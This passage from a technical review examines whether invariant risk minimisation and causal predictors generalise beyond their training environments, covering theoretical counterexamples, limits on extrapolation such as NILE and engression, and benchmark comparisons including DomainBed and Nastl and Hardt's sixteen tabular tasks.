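Two environments can be enough when there are only two features, but images may have hundreds of unstable features, and these can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose that in one country, cows average 0.5 above the overall mean for background greenness and 1.5 above for background brightness, and camels average the same amounts below. In a second country, the two figures are swapped. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of animal. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 2 above the mean for cows and 2 below for camels in both countries.

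Suppose also that the animal's shape gives a stable score of 1 above average for cows and 1 below for camels, again with a standard deviation of 1. Shape alone identifies 84% of the animals correctly, the sum of the background features 92%, and shape and sum together 96%. IRM would choose the classifier that uses both, because it is the best one in both countries and has the lowest error. In a third country where cows score 1 below average on both background features and camels 1 above, its accuracy would be 28%. Training data from a third country with different averages would usually have shown that the sum's relationship to the animal is not stable.

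*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the general rule for models of this kind. If the observations are a linear function of the underlying features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more environments than unstable features, apart from rare coincidences. Otherwise, if the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error. This is true even with infinitely many examples from each environment, so more data per country would not help.

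Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that a linear IRM solution carries over to all environments if training includes at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied ones, where d is the number of observed dimensions and r is the number that the representation keeps. With five stable and five unstable features, their condition requires seven environments and the later one requires six. They called their theorem pessimistic because it requires more environments as the number of parameters in the representation grows. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, but one of those experiments, Coloured MNIST, has only one unstable feature.

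For nonlinear predictors, the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input resembles the training data, and otherwise predicts as an ordinarily trained predictor would. It looks almost perfectly invariant in training because, with many unstable features, so few training examples fall outside the familiar region that the penalty is exponentially small. Distinguishing it from a truly stable predictor would take exponentially many examples. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input is unfamiliar, and if the unstable correlations have also reversed, the predictor is wrong almost every time.

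The construction shows that a low IRM penalty cannot guarantee good predictions far from the training environments, although it is artificial and doesn't prove that training a real network would produce such a predictor. The same argument applies to V-REx and several related objectives. Arjovsky and colleagues had no theorem for nonlinear predictors and acknowledged that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect good predictions outside the combined support of the training environments.

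### When the penalty misses its target

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, which is a weaker condition than the original. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether an unstable predictor could satisfy this weaker condition and still have a low error. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in a version of Coloured MNIST reduced to two yes/no inputs, the digit's class and the colour.

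In their example, the digit matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. The colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The labels are 1 and −1. Take the images whose digit suggests 1. With an extremely large penalty, IRMv1 learns to predict 0.96 if the colour agrees and 0.29 if it doesn't:

| | Prediction | True average, first environment | True average, second environment | True average, test |
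|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour agree | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Digit and colour disagree | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

In both training environments, the first prediction is slightly too high and the second is too low. The two mistakes balance, so multiplying all the predictions by the same number would not reduce the error, and the penalty is zero. A truly stable predictor would give 0.8 in both rows.

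The test loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 for the stable predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRMv1, so IRMv1 relies on colour more than ordinary training does, even though it was designed to ignore it. Adding environments in which the colour matches more than 72% of the time would not change the result. However, only the predictors' confidence suffers. All three still pick the class that the digit suggests, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment. In experiments with real images and neural networks, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test error.

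Sampling noise causes a different problem, because no two finite samples have exactly the same correlations, even if the underlying relation is identical. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit is wrong 25% of the time, changed this figure to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes to the colours. The strict form of the condition had allowed the stable predictor before these changes, but afterwards it allowed only the constant prediction 0, which is stable because it doesn't depend on the input. A smaller λ allows for such differences, but nobody has a principled way of choosing it without seeing the test environment.

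*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different objective, MRI, and compares it with IRMv1 on four synthetic tasks. With one optimisation method, IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69 on all three classification tasks, the same as always giving both classes a probability of 50%. With a second method, IRMv1's test losses were 0.51, 0.69 and 0.47, while MRI's were 0.47, 0.64 and 0.29, close to the 0.47, 0.58 and 0.24 of a predictor that used only the stable features. Some of IRMv1's failures are therefore due to its penalty and the way people optimise it. But the designers knew which features were stable in all four tasks, and better optimisation cannot make up for environments that never varied in the relevant way.

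Even a perfect search for stable relations depends on how the unseen environments resemble the training ones. Kamath and colleagues consider environments that each have a different value, between 0 and 1, of a parameter that controls the data distribution. They construct a case where the distribution changes continuously with the parameter, yet a relation that holds at every value below a quarter fails at higher values. Even infinitely many training environments with values below a quarter would not reveal the failure.

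Stable relations are much easier to find if each probability is an analytic function of the dial, such as a polynomial, whose values on any short stretch determine it everywhere. When the inputs and targets take finitely many values, almost any two settings are then enough to identify the relations that are stable across the whole range, at least under the original, stricter definition of invariance. The two-input version of Coloured MNIST meets this condition because its probabilities change linearly with the share of miscoloured digits. Hospitals and countries may not differ so regularly, and data from the training environments alone cannot establish that they do.

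## Does knowing the causes settle what happens beyond the observed range?

Comparing environments can help find a causal function, but only at inputs that some environment has produced. Suppose a randomised trial gives patients between 0 and 10 mg of a drug, with enough patients to show the average effect of each dose exactly. Over this range, a dose of x mg has an average effect of 100x/(x + 10) points on some scale, so 10 mg gives 50 points. Because the trial assigned doses at random, no hidden cause can explain the relation. A doctor would then have the correct causal graph and the correct causal function at every tested dose, but still couldn't work out the effect of 40 mg.

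### Why the causal function is not enough

Christiansen and colleagues prove that the answer is out of reach if the causal function could be any continuous curve. Let f be the true curve, and suppose a forecaster proposes some continuous predictor p for all doses. We can then construct a rival curve h:

- From 0 to 10 mg, h equals f.
- From 20 to 40 mg, h equals p + γ, where γ is any number we like.
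- Between 10 and 20 mg, h joins the two pieces without a jump.

If h were the causal function and the graph, noise and tested doses were unchanged, the trial would have produced the same data. But if a new policy gave patients doses between 20 and 40 mg, each prediction for them would be off by γ plus noise.

Let ε be the share of patients who get such doses, and σ² the variance of the noise, which may include hidden causes. The forecaster's mean squared error under h is at least

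εγ² − 2γσ√ε.

The second term allows for a policy that links the dose to the hidden causes. Someone who knew h would have an error of only σ². Since εγ² grows faster than the other terms, we can make the forecaster's excess error at least any chosen amount c by setting γ = (σ + √(2σ² + c))/√ε. With σ = 1 and a tenth of patients in the new range, a gap of 35.1 points makes the excess at least 100.

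The forecaster may still be right, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee. The causal knowledge is still useful because it means that a small trial at 40 mg would settle the effect of that dose, regardless of later changes in who receives it.

The same gap can occur one step earlier in the causal chain. Suppose the shops know that sales rise in a straight line with advertising, and head office offers a bigger discount on advertising space than ever before. Nobody knows how much the shops will then advertise, because their responses to past discounts don't determine their response to a larger one. Christiansen and colleagues show that any linear predictor of sales other than the causal one can then have an arbitrarily large error. The causal predictor's error stays at the noise variance, because its straight line holds for any amount of advertising.

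### Assumptions about the shape of the curve

Extrapolation is possible if no two candidate functions agree on the support but differ elsewhere. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for cases where the data determine the causal function on the support and interventions either remove the influence of hidden causes on the input or leave it unchanged. The result holds however far the new inputs are from the support. Straight lines and polynomials of a fixed degree meet the condition on candidate functions, but smooth curves in general do not.

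The table gives the possible effects of two untested doses under different assumptions, all of which fit the trial perfectly.

| Assumption about the curve | Effect of 12 mg | Effect of 40 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | anything | anything |
| Continuous and always rising | 50 or more | 50 or more |
| Slope always between −10 and 10 | 30 to 70 | −250 to 350 |
| Straight beyond 10 mg, with no corner | 55 | 125 |
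| Of the form ax/(x + b) | 54.5 | 80 |

The last two assumptions each give a single answer. The answers nearly agree at 12 mg but differ by 45 points at 40 mg, and the trial cannot show which assumption is right. A pharmacologist might favour the last one because the drug works by binding to a limited number of receptors, which gradually fill up. That is also causal knowledge, but an arrow from dose to effect doesn't include it. As with the square-root curve, the prediction depends on the form of the law.

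Christiansen and colleagues build the straight-line assumption into a method called NILE, for "Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator". It is meant for data with a hidden common cause and an instrumental variable. Within the observed range, it fits a flexible curve that minimises

squared error + λ × (part of the error predictable from the instrument)² + a penalty for curvature.

The method chooses the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer finds a link between the instrument and the errors. It continues the curve along its tangent outside the range of observed inputs.

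The tests of NILE used simulated datasets of 200 observations, generated from 100 different curves for each setting. An existing instrumental-variable method with no rule for extrapolation was slightly better within the observed range but worse under strong interventions. Ordinary regression, extended in the same straight line beyond the data, matched NILE when there was no hidden cause but became more biased as the hidden cause grew stronger. The instrument therefore corrects for the hidden cause, while the straight line extends the curve past the data. But all the simulated curves were straight at the ends, so the experiments don't show how often real curves are.

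A limit on the slope is a weaker assumption and gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the true function never changes by more than K per unit of input, and no test point is further than d from the data. Take any predictor that is correct on the data and obeys the same limit. At the nearest data point it equals the true function. Over the distance d, each can move by at most Kd, and in the worst case they move in opposite directions, so they end up at most 2Kd apart. If every intervention removes confounding, the excess squared error is therefore at most

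(2Kd)² = 4d²K².

For K = 1, the bound is 1 at d = 0.5 and 100 at d = 5. With a noise variance of 1, the first could double the unavoidable error, and the second could multiply it by 101. A more cautious forecast, the value at the nearest data point, can do better. The true function can differ from that value by at most Kd, and squaring this gives bounds of 0.25 and 25. If only some of the interventions remove confounding, Christiansen and colleagues' bound has an extra term, 4dKσ, which raises it from 1 and 100 to 3 and 120 when σ = 1.

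### What neural networks do by default

People who train a neural network rarely state an assumption about what happens outside the data, but the network's design and training supply one. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces, so it must eventually become straight in every direction. They proved that along any line from the origin, the slope quickly approaches a constant, with the remaining difference shrinking in proportion to 1/t at distance t.

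The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealised setting called the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same behaviour. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, R² was always above 0.99.

A network that learned y = x² between −1 and 1 and then continued at the curve's slope at 1 would predict 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks extrapolated well on linear functions but badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root ones. Even for a linear target, the guarantee of correct extrapolation requires training data in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs always had the same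 sign. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in those directions.

The network's design can also supply a better assumption. Networks with other types of unit extrapolated well when the unit resembled the target function. For example, networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function well with two layers, but not with four. To find shortest paths in graphs larger than those in training, a network can have the minimum operation built in, so that it only has to learn addition. In both cases, someone had to know or search for the right kind of nonlinearity.

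Later work has qualified the theorem without overturning it. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that extrapolation is quadratic when the new point is very close to the origin rather than very far from it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that people often overstate the result, which describes what training converges to and applies only to ReLU units. Many modern networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that flattens out on one side and keeps rising on the other. In their measurements, a GELU network's error grew on both sides, even though GELU itself flattens out on one.

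Rocha and colleagues also show why a good fit within the training range does not guarantee accuracy outside it. They fitted x² with a ReLU network of twelve units, and increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error within the training range from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data only helped the network to place its corners, and its output beyond the last corner was still a straight line. They conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is reasonable for exact answers at any distance, but the slope bound shows that approximate answers near the data require much less.

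Training several networks and checking whether they disagree does not always reveal bad extrapolation. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, suggest using the spread of such an ensemble as a measure of uncertainty, but Rocha and colleagues report a case where this fails. Their target was a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone, while ensembles of networks gave confident wrong answers to those same queries.

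### Almost every new image is outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the looser definition of extrapolation, as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples. Image classifiers can work even when they extrapolate in this sense. The paper cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

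Balestriero and colleagues show that the chance of a new image falling inside the hull of the training images depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, even if the data lie along a single winding curve. Images that vary in only a few ways can therefore still fall outside the hull if the variation is curved. Using a network's internal features instead of pixels doesn't help much. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and selected some of its 512 features at random. With 10 features, 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

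Krueger and colleagues had already noted this in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. They credited the observation to a 2009 textbook by Hastie and colleagues, and explained that in high dimensions most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also measured how far outside the training hull test images lie. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the distance was only about 27% of the hull's diameter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification needs significant but limited extrapolation even with 64 features.

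Balestriero and colleagues conclude that an input's falling outside the hull doesn't indicate that a model will do badly on it, since excellent models routinely handle such inputs. This doesn't weaken the impossibility theorem, which concerns inputs outside the support, such as the doctor's 40 mg dose. New photographs from the same source are inside the support even when they fall outside the hull.

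### Noise that reaches past the data

Data sometimes contain information about inputs slightly beyond their own range. Most regression models add noise to the output, Y = g(X) + noise. Shen and Meinshausen consider noise added to the input instead, Y = g(X + noise). Suppose patients in the trial take in up to 2 mg more or less than their recorded dose. Some patients recorded at 10 mg then respond as if they had received 12 mg. Detecting this requires the full distribution of responses at 10 mg, not just the average.

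Their method, engression, therefore fits a model that can simulate the whole distribution of Y for each x. It minimises

average |actual − simulated| − ½ × average |simulated − another simulated|,

where both simulated values come from the same x. Minimising the first term alone would make the model produce only the median response. The second term rewards variety, and together they have their minimum when the simulated distribution matches the real one.

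Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g up to the largest recorded input plus the largest possible noise, which is 12 mg in this example. The theorem assumes that g is smooth, nonlinear and always rising or always falling, and that the noise is symmetric, independent of X and added to X before g is applied. Larger noise extends the range over which g can be recovered, and with unbounded noise the data determine g everywhere. If the noise is added to the output instead, the possible error beyond the data is infinite for the same class of curves. The additive noise that can reveal which variable is the cause is also added to the output, so it does not help with extrapolation.

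At 12 mg, the method gives the correct median response but not necessarily the correct mean, because some patients recorded at 12 mg would take in up to 14 mg. But the uncertainty in the mean grows slowly. If g rises by at most 1 point per mg and the noise is spread evenly, the means from two engression solutions differ by at most 0.125 points at 11 mg, compared with 1 point for ordinary regression.

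If the noise is added after g is applied, engression can extrapolate along a straight line. Shen and Meinshausen prove this for a quadratic curve observed at only two inputs. For y = x + x² + noise, observed at x = 1 and x = 2, engression approaches the line 4x − 2. It would predict 38 at x = 10, where the true average is 110, but ordinary regression with a quadratic could predict any value there, since infinitely many quadratics pass through two points.

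They also tried engression on air quality data, predicting nitrogen oxides from the level of certain hydrocarbons. They trained only on the lowest quarter of hydrocarbon levels and repeated the fit with networks of 3 to 9 layers and different random starting points. Engression predicted well for some distance past the training range before its predictions began to diverge moderately. With ordinary regression on the same networks, predictions scattered widely as soon as they left that range. Neither pollutant needs to cause the other for this to work, so the example is evidence that a correlation can be extrapolated with the right assumption about noise. Predicting what would happen if someone changed the hydrocarbon level would still require ruling out common causes, such as traffic.

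### Interventions that nobody has tried

An input can also fall outside the support by combining familiar values in a new way. The hospital that never gave more than 50 mg to anyone over 70 has no data on 80-year-olds taking 80 mg. Suppose its drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in 60-year-olds on 40 mg, by 14 in 80-year-olds on 40 mg, and by 18 in 60-year-olds on 80 mg. If the effects of age and dose add, an 80-year-old on 80 mg can expect a drop of 14 + 18 − 10 = 22 points. If they multiply, the causal graph is the same but the expected drop is 14 × 18/10 = 25.2 points.

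Several recent methods use assumptions of this kind for images or cell measurements, where the causes are hidden and a program must infer them. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an image results from two hidden variables. One determines the label, such as "cow", and stays within its training range. The other, such as the background or the camera angle, can move outside its training range but does not affect the label. A classifier then only has to recover the first variable, even from a single unfamiliar image.

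They prove that this is possible in two situations. If the second variable affects only a few pixels, it can move any distance from its training range, so a cow on the moon is still recognisable. If it may affect every pixel, as a camera angle does, it must stay close to that range, and the classes must be few and distinct enough not to be confused. A cat seen from behind, for example, might look like another animal. Causal knowledge helps here because it allows an unfamiliar input to be treated as a familiar cause plus an irrelevant change. But the result depends on the change being irrelevant to the label and the cause staying within its training range.

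Other methods try to predict how a new intervention will affect the hidden variables. According to Kong and colleagues, Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the hidden variables depend linearly on the intervention. Under that assumption, a line fitted to the effects of weak interventions also predicts the effects of strong ones, even if the hidden variables produce the observed data in a complicated way.

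*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) of perturbations, such as drugs or changes to genes. By this account, a cell's hidden state follows a bell curve, and each perturbation shifts the average state by an amount that depends linearly on the perturbation's numerical label. If the training perturbations together shift the state in every direction, the data determine their effects, apart from a rotation or reflection of the hidden coordinates.

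Yi and colleagues treat this and several related models as cases of one framework. A condition, such as an environment or a drug, sets the distribution of hidden "concepts", and the concepts produce the observed features. For each hidden state c, they compare a condition a with a baseline a₀ through

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

which measures how much more or less likely the condition makes that state. Two models that agree on all the observed conditions also agree on a new one exactly when these differences still match there, once we translate the hidden variables of one model into those of the other. Nothing guarantees this by default. A model could keep its distributions for all the observed conditions and change the one for the new condition at will, just as the rival dose curve changed only beyond 10 mg.

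They prove that the differences do match if they depend linearly on a fixed numerical description of the condition, and the new condition's description is a weighted sum of observed ones with weights that add up to 1. For example, an untreated cell can be described as (0, 0), cells with one of two genes switched off as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a cell with both switched off as (1, 1). Since (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0), the results of the first three experiments determine the result of the fourth. This is the same additive calculation as for age and dose, applied to log-probabilities.

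A causal description can include interactions between genes. If 20 genes interact only in pairs, measuring the untreated cells, the 20 single changes and the 190 pairs (211 conditions in total) is enough to predict all 1,048,576 combinations. If three or more genes also interact as a group, the prediction for any combination that contains them can be wrong, and the 211 experiments would not show the error.

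Causal structure itself provides the additive rule when two interventions change different mechanisms and leave the others alone. The log-probability differences for the combined intervention are then the sum of the separate ones. Suppose the mining town has had an influenza winter, when half of healthy people coughed, and at another time better ventilation cut the share of exposed people from 50% to 25%. With better ventilation, 35% of people have the lung disease. If an influenza winter follows, 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 50% = 64% of the town will cough, although nobody has observed the two changes together.

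These theorems assume that every condition can produce every hidden state, so their predictions for new conditions never involve a state outside the support. A bell curve formally satisfies this assumption, but real samples are finite. If two gene changes each raise the same hidden quantity by three standard deviations, the double change should raise it by six, a level that only about one cell in 740 reaches in either single experiment. The relation between such extreme states and the measured features must therefore be estimated from very few cells, which constrain a flexible curve little more than the data constrain the dose curve at 40 mg.

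## Do causal predictors generalise better on real data?

In theory, a predictor that uses all the direct causes of its target stays accurate when other parts of the system change, provided that its inputs resemble the training data. How much this helps in practice depends on how real hospitals, regions and years differ. In several large comparisons since 2020, ordinary training (ERM) has usually done at least as well as causal methods. Researchers disagree about whether the methods or the datasets are at fault.

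### Image and hospital benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) criticised earlier comparisons for using different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed that runs competing methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, or environments. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, so a network might be trained on the first three and tested on the sketches. None of the methods, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), reliably beat a careful implementation of ERM.

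Results depended heavily on how people chose a method's settings, such as the weight of IRM's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing them. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) recount that most of the gains such methods had shown on Coloured MNIST, the task with misleadingly coloured digits, disappeared when people stopped using the test environment to choose settings.

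DomainBed also has a weakness. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. A test domain made of photographs is hardly unseen to a network that has already learned from a huge collection of photographs. Pretraining may hide differences between methods, even though it is available to all of them.

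A second finding suggested that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on satellite images, wildlife photographs, a synthetic task and variants of two standard image collections. Models' accuracy on the training distribution had a strong positive correlation with their accuracy on the new one. If models often gained accuracy in training from correlations that fail elsewhere, the most accurate ones should have lost the most accuracy on the new distribution.

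Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive care records from four regions. On the X-rays, no method consistently did significantly better than ERM. The researchers then made the shifts harsher. In one scenario, they gave the models an extra feature, a copy of the correct answer with some entries reversed. In the version with the strongest correlation, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training environments, and for 90% in the test environment. On the intensive care data, some methods beat ERM in some of these artificial scenarios, but only slightly, and only when the misleading correlation was strong.

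### Sixteen tasks, with and without the non-causes

When a method that searches for stable relations fails, the search may be to blame. Nastl and Hardt therefore chose the causes by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. Their 16 tasks all ask a yes/no question about data in tables, for example whether someone has diabetes, votes, is unemployed or dies in hospital. They sorted the features as follows:

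- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- Arguably causal: all the causal features, plus those that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- Anti-causal: the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis may lead people to change how they live. High blood pressure and high cholesterol are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

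| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Answering a question correctly (ASSISTments) | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method for 50 trials and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 models, and the robustness checks from another 460,000.

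| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both the training and the new domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models on causal features often just predicted the more common label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
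| Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models on arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

"Up to error bars" means that a statistical tie does not count against using all the features. The case against the short causal lists is therefore stronger than the case against the longer ones. In 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy fell by indistinguishable amounts from the old domain to the new one, whether the model used all features or only the arguably causal ones. The exception was hospital mortality, where accuracy fell less with the causal features, but the model just predicted the more common outcome.

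On their own, anti-causal features did not predict significantly better than a constant guess in any of the five tasks, and in two of them they did extremely badly in the new domain. This may be partly because a feature can improve accuracy only when it changes the guess. Suppose that 12% of people have diabetes, and 25% of people with high blood pressure do. The best guess is "no" for everybody, so knowing blood pressure alone doesn't improve accuracy. But if someone's age and weight already put the probability at 40%, high blood pressure may raise it to 60% and change the guess to "yes". Nastl and Hardt also scored the models by balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, and reached the same conclusions.

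Algorithms that infer causes from the data were little help. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) returned at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from conditional independences, did so in four of 14 tasks. It classified the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although that is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

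Some causal labels are bound to be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether a single mistake could change the outcome. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. A smaller set clearly beat the full one only in the ASSISTments task. Every set that did so left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding, which is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly. Dropping it made the predictor generalise better, which is the opposite of what the strong reading of the causal thesis implies, and Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this.

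### Why might all the features do better?

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason, as a starting point for further work. If all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in every other. This depends on what the weights may depend on. Suppose the new domain multiplies the frequency of each combination of features x and label y by w(x, y). Then

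q(y | x) = w(x, y) · p(y | x) / (sum of w(x, y′) · p(y′ | x) over all labels y′).

If w depends only on x, it cancels, and q(y | x) = p(y | x). This is covariate shift, where the relation between the full set of features and the label stays the same. If w also depends on the label, the claim can fail. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain record are ill. If a second hospital sees twice as many of both the ill and the healthy patients with this record, the best guess is still "ill". But if it sees three times as many of the healthy ones and the same number of ill ones, the ratio of ill to healthy is 0.7 to 0.9, so only 44% are ill and the best guess is "healthy".

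For classification, the probabilities can change somewhat as long as the more likely label for each x stays the same. In the example, the best guess changes only if the weight on healthy patients exceeds 7/3. The models must also come close to the best possible classifier, which is more realistic with 25 features than with 7,491. If both conditions hold, extra features cannot hurt, regardless of the causal structure, because the best classifier can ignore useless ones.

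Causes alone may even be less stable than causes and non-causes together, if some causes are missing from the data. In half of the 16 tasks, the causal list has five features or fewer, and nobody believes that four features are all the causes of diabetes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse this situation with the equations

Y := C1 + C2 + noise
X := C1 − C2 + noise

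where C1, C2 and both noise terms have variance 1. Nobody records C1. X does not affect Y, but it is a proxy for C1, as a laboratory measurement may be for an unmeasured state of the body. A model trained on these data with C2 alone predicts C2, while one trained with both features predicts 1.5 · C2 + 0.5 · X. The mean squared errors are:

| Change after training | C2 alone | C2 and the proxy X |
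|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of the hidden cause rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 8 | 2 | 3.5 |

The proxy helps most when the hidden cause shifts, because it carries some information about the shift. It makes predictions worse only when something disturbs the proxy itself badly enough, so no fixed choice of features is best for both kinds of change.

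Zuo and Wang find the same pattern in 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment. A regression on all four weather variables had an average squared error of 35.08 on held-out days. ICP accepted no features, so it could only predict the average, and its error was 47.44.

Their own method selects which variables to use from each new day's weather data, without any rental counts, and had an error of 33.78. A more flexible model that adjusts all its weights to the day's weather had a still lower error of 30.37, but that flexibility can be risky. On census data from the American states, a version that used a simple summary of each state had an error of 24.11 for Alaska, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

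Such methods also cannot distinguish extra variation in C1 from extra noise in X, however much unlabelled data they use, because both change the recorded features in exactly the same way. The model should keep X in the first case but may have to drop it in the second.

### Did the datasets give causes a fair chance?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, three of those where models limited to causal features had trailed models with all the features by the most. It looked at how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including birthplace and race in the income task and age in the insurance task. It changed little or not at all for many of the other features. On these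 data, limiting a model to causal features therefore left it relying on relations that shifted between domains and removed many that were stable.

They infer that the labels are wrong or that hidden variables confound the relations. A third explanation is possible even if the labels are correct. The invariance theorem applies to all the direct causes together, so the relation between one cause and the target can change just because another cause became more common.

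They add a small simulation based on y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where x is the causal feature and r stands for the other features. During training, s = 1. If s is still 1 in the test, the model with all the features predicts better, and if s is −1, the causal model does. With independent features of variance 1, b = 1 and noise of variance 1, the causal model's mean squared error is 2 in both cases, while the other model's is 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1. The illustration is awkward because r appears in the equation that produces y, which would make it a cause too. The simulation shows that a model predicts badly when it relies on a relation that reverses, whether or not the relation is causal.

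The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues largely agree, but criticise them for not checking whether features were stable before calling a model causal. That check would favour the weaker reading of the thesis, in which features are selected by stability. The check needs labelled data from several domains, and a feature that was stable across all of them may still shift in the next.

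A broader objection, made by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that most popular benchmark datasets contain no shift that would penalise a model for using a spurious correlation. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) state that in a useful test, the non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

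A simple calculation shows why. Imagine a group of models that judge a share a of animal photographs by the background and the rest by the animal's shape. Shape gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere. The background gives it 90% of the time in training and m% of the time in the new domain. The two accuracies, in per cent, are then

training: 80 + 10a
new domain: 80 + (m − 80)a.

If m is 85, the background has become less reliable, but the models that use it most are still the best in both domains, and the accuracies lie on a rising line. Relying on the background does harm only if m drops below 80, and the line then slopes down. Ignoring the background has no benefit when m is 85, so a benchmark with that value can't show one.

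Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that in most of them, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in new ones. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Their argument explains why ERM wins on the existing benchmarks, but it doesn't establish that those benchmarks are unrepresentative. The shifts between hospitals and between camera locations are real, and if most real shifts are this mild, ERM is the sensible default. Keeping only the datasets where shortcuts fail would show whether causal methods can help, but not how often they are needed.

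### What an average can hide

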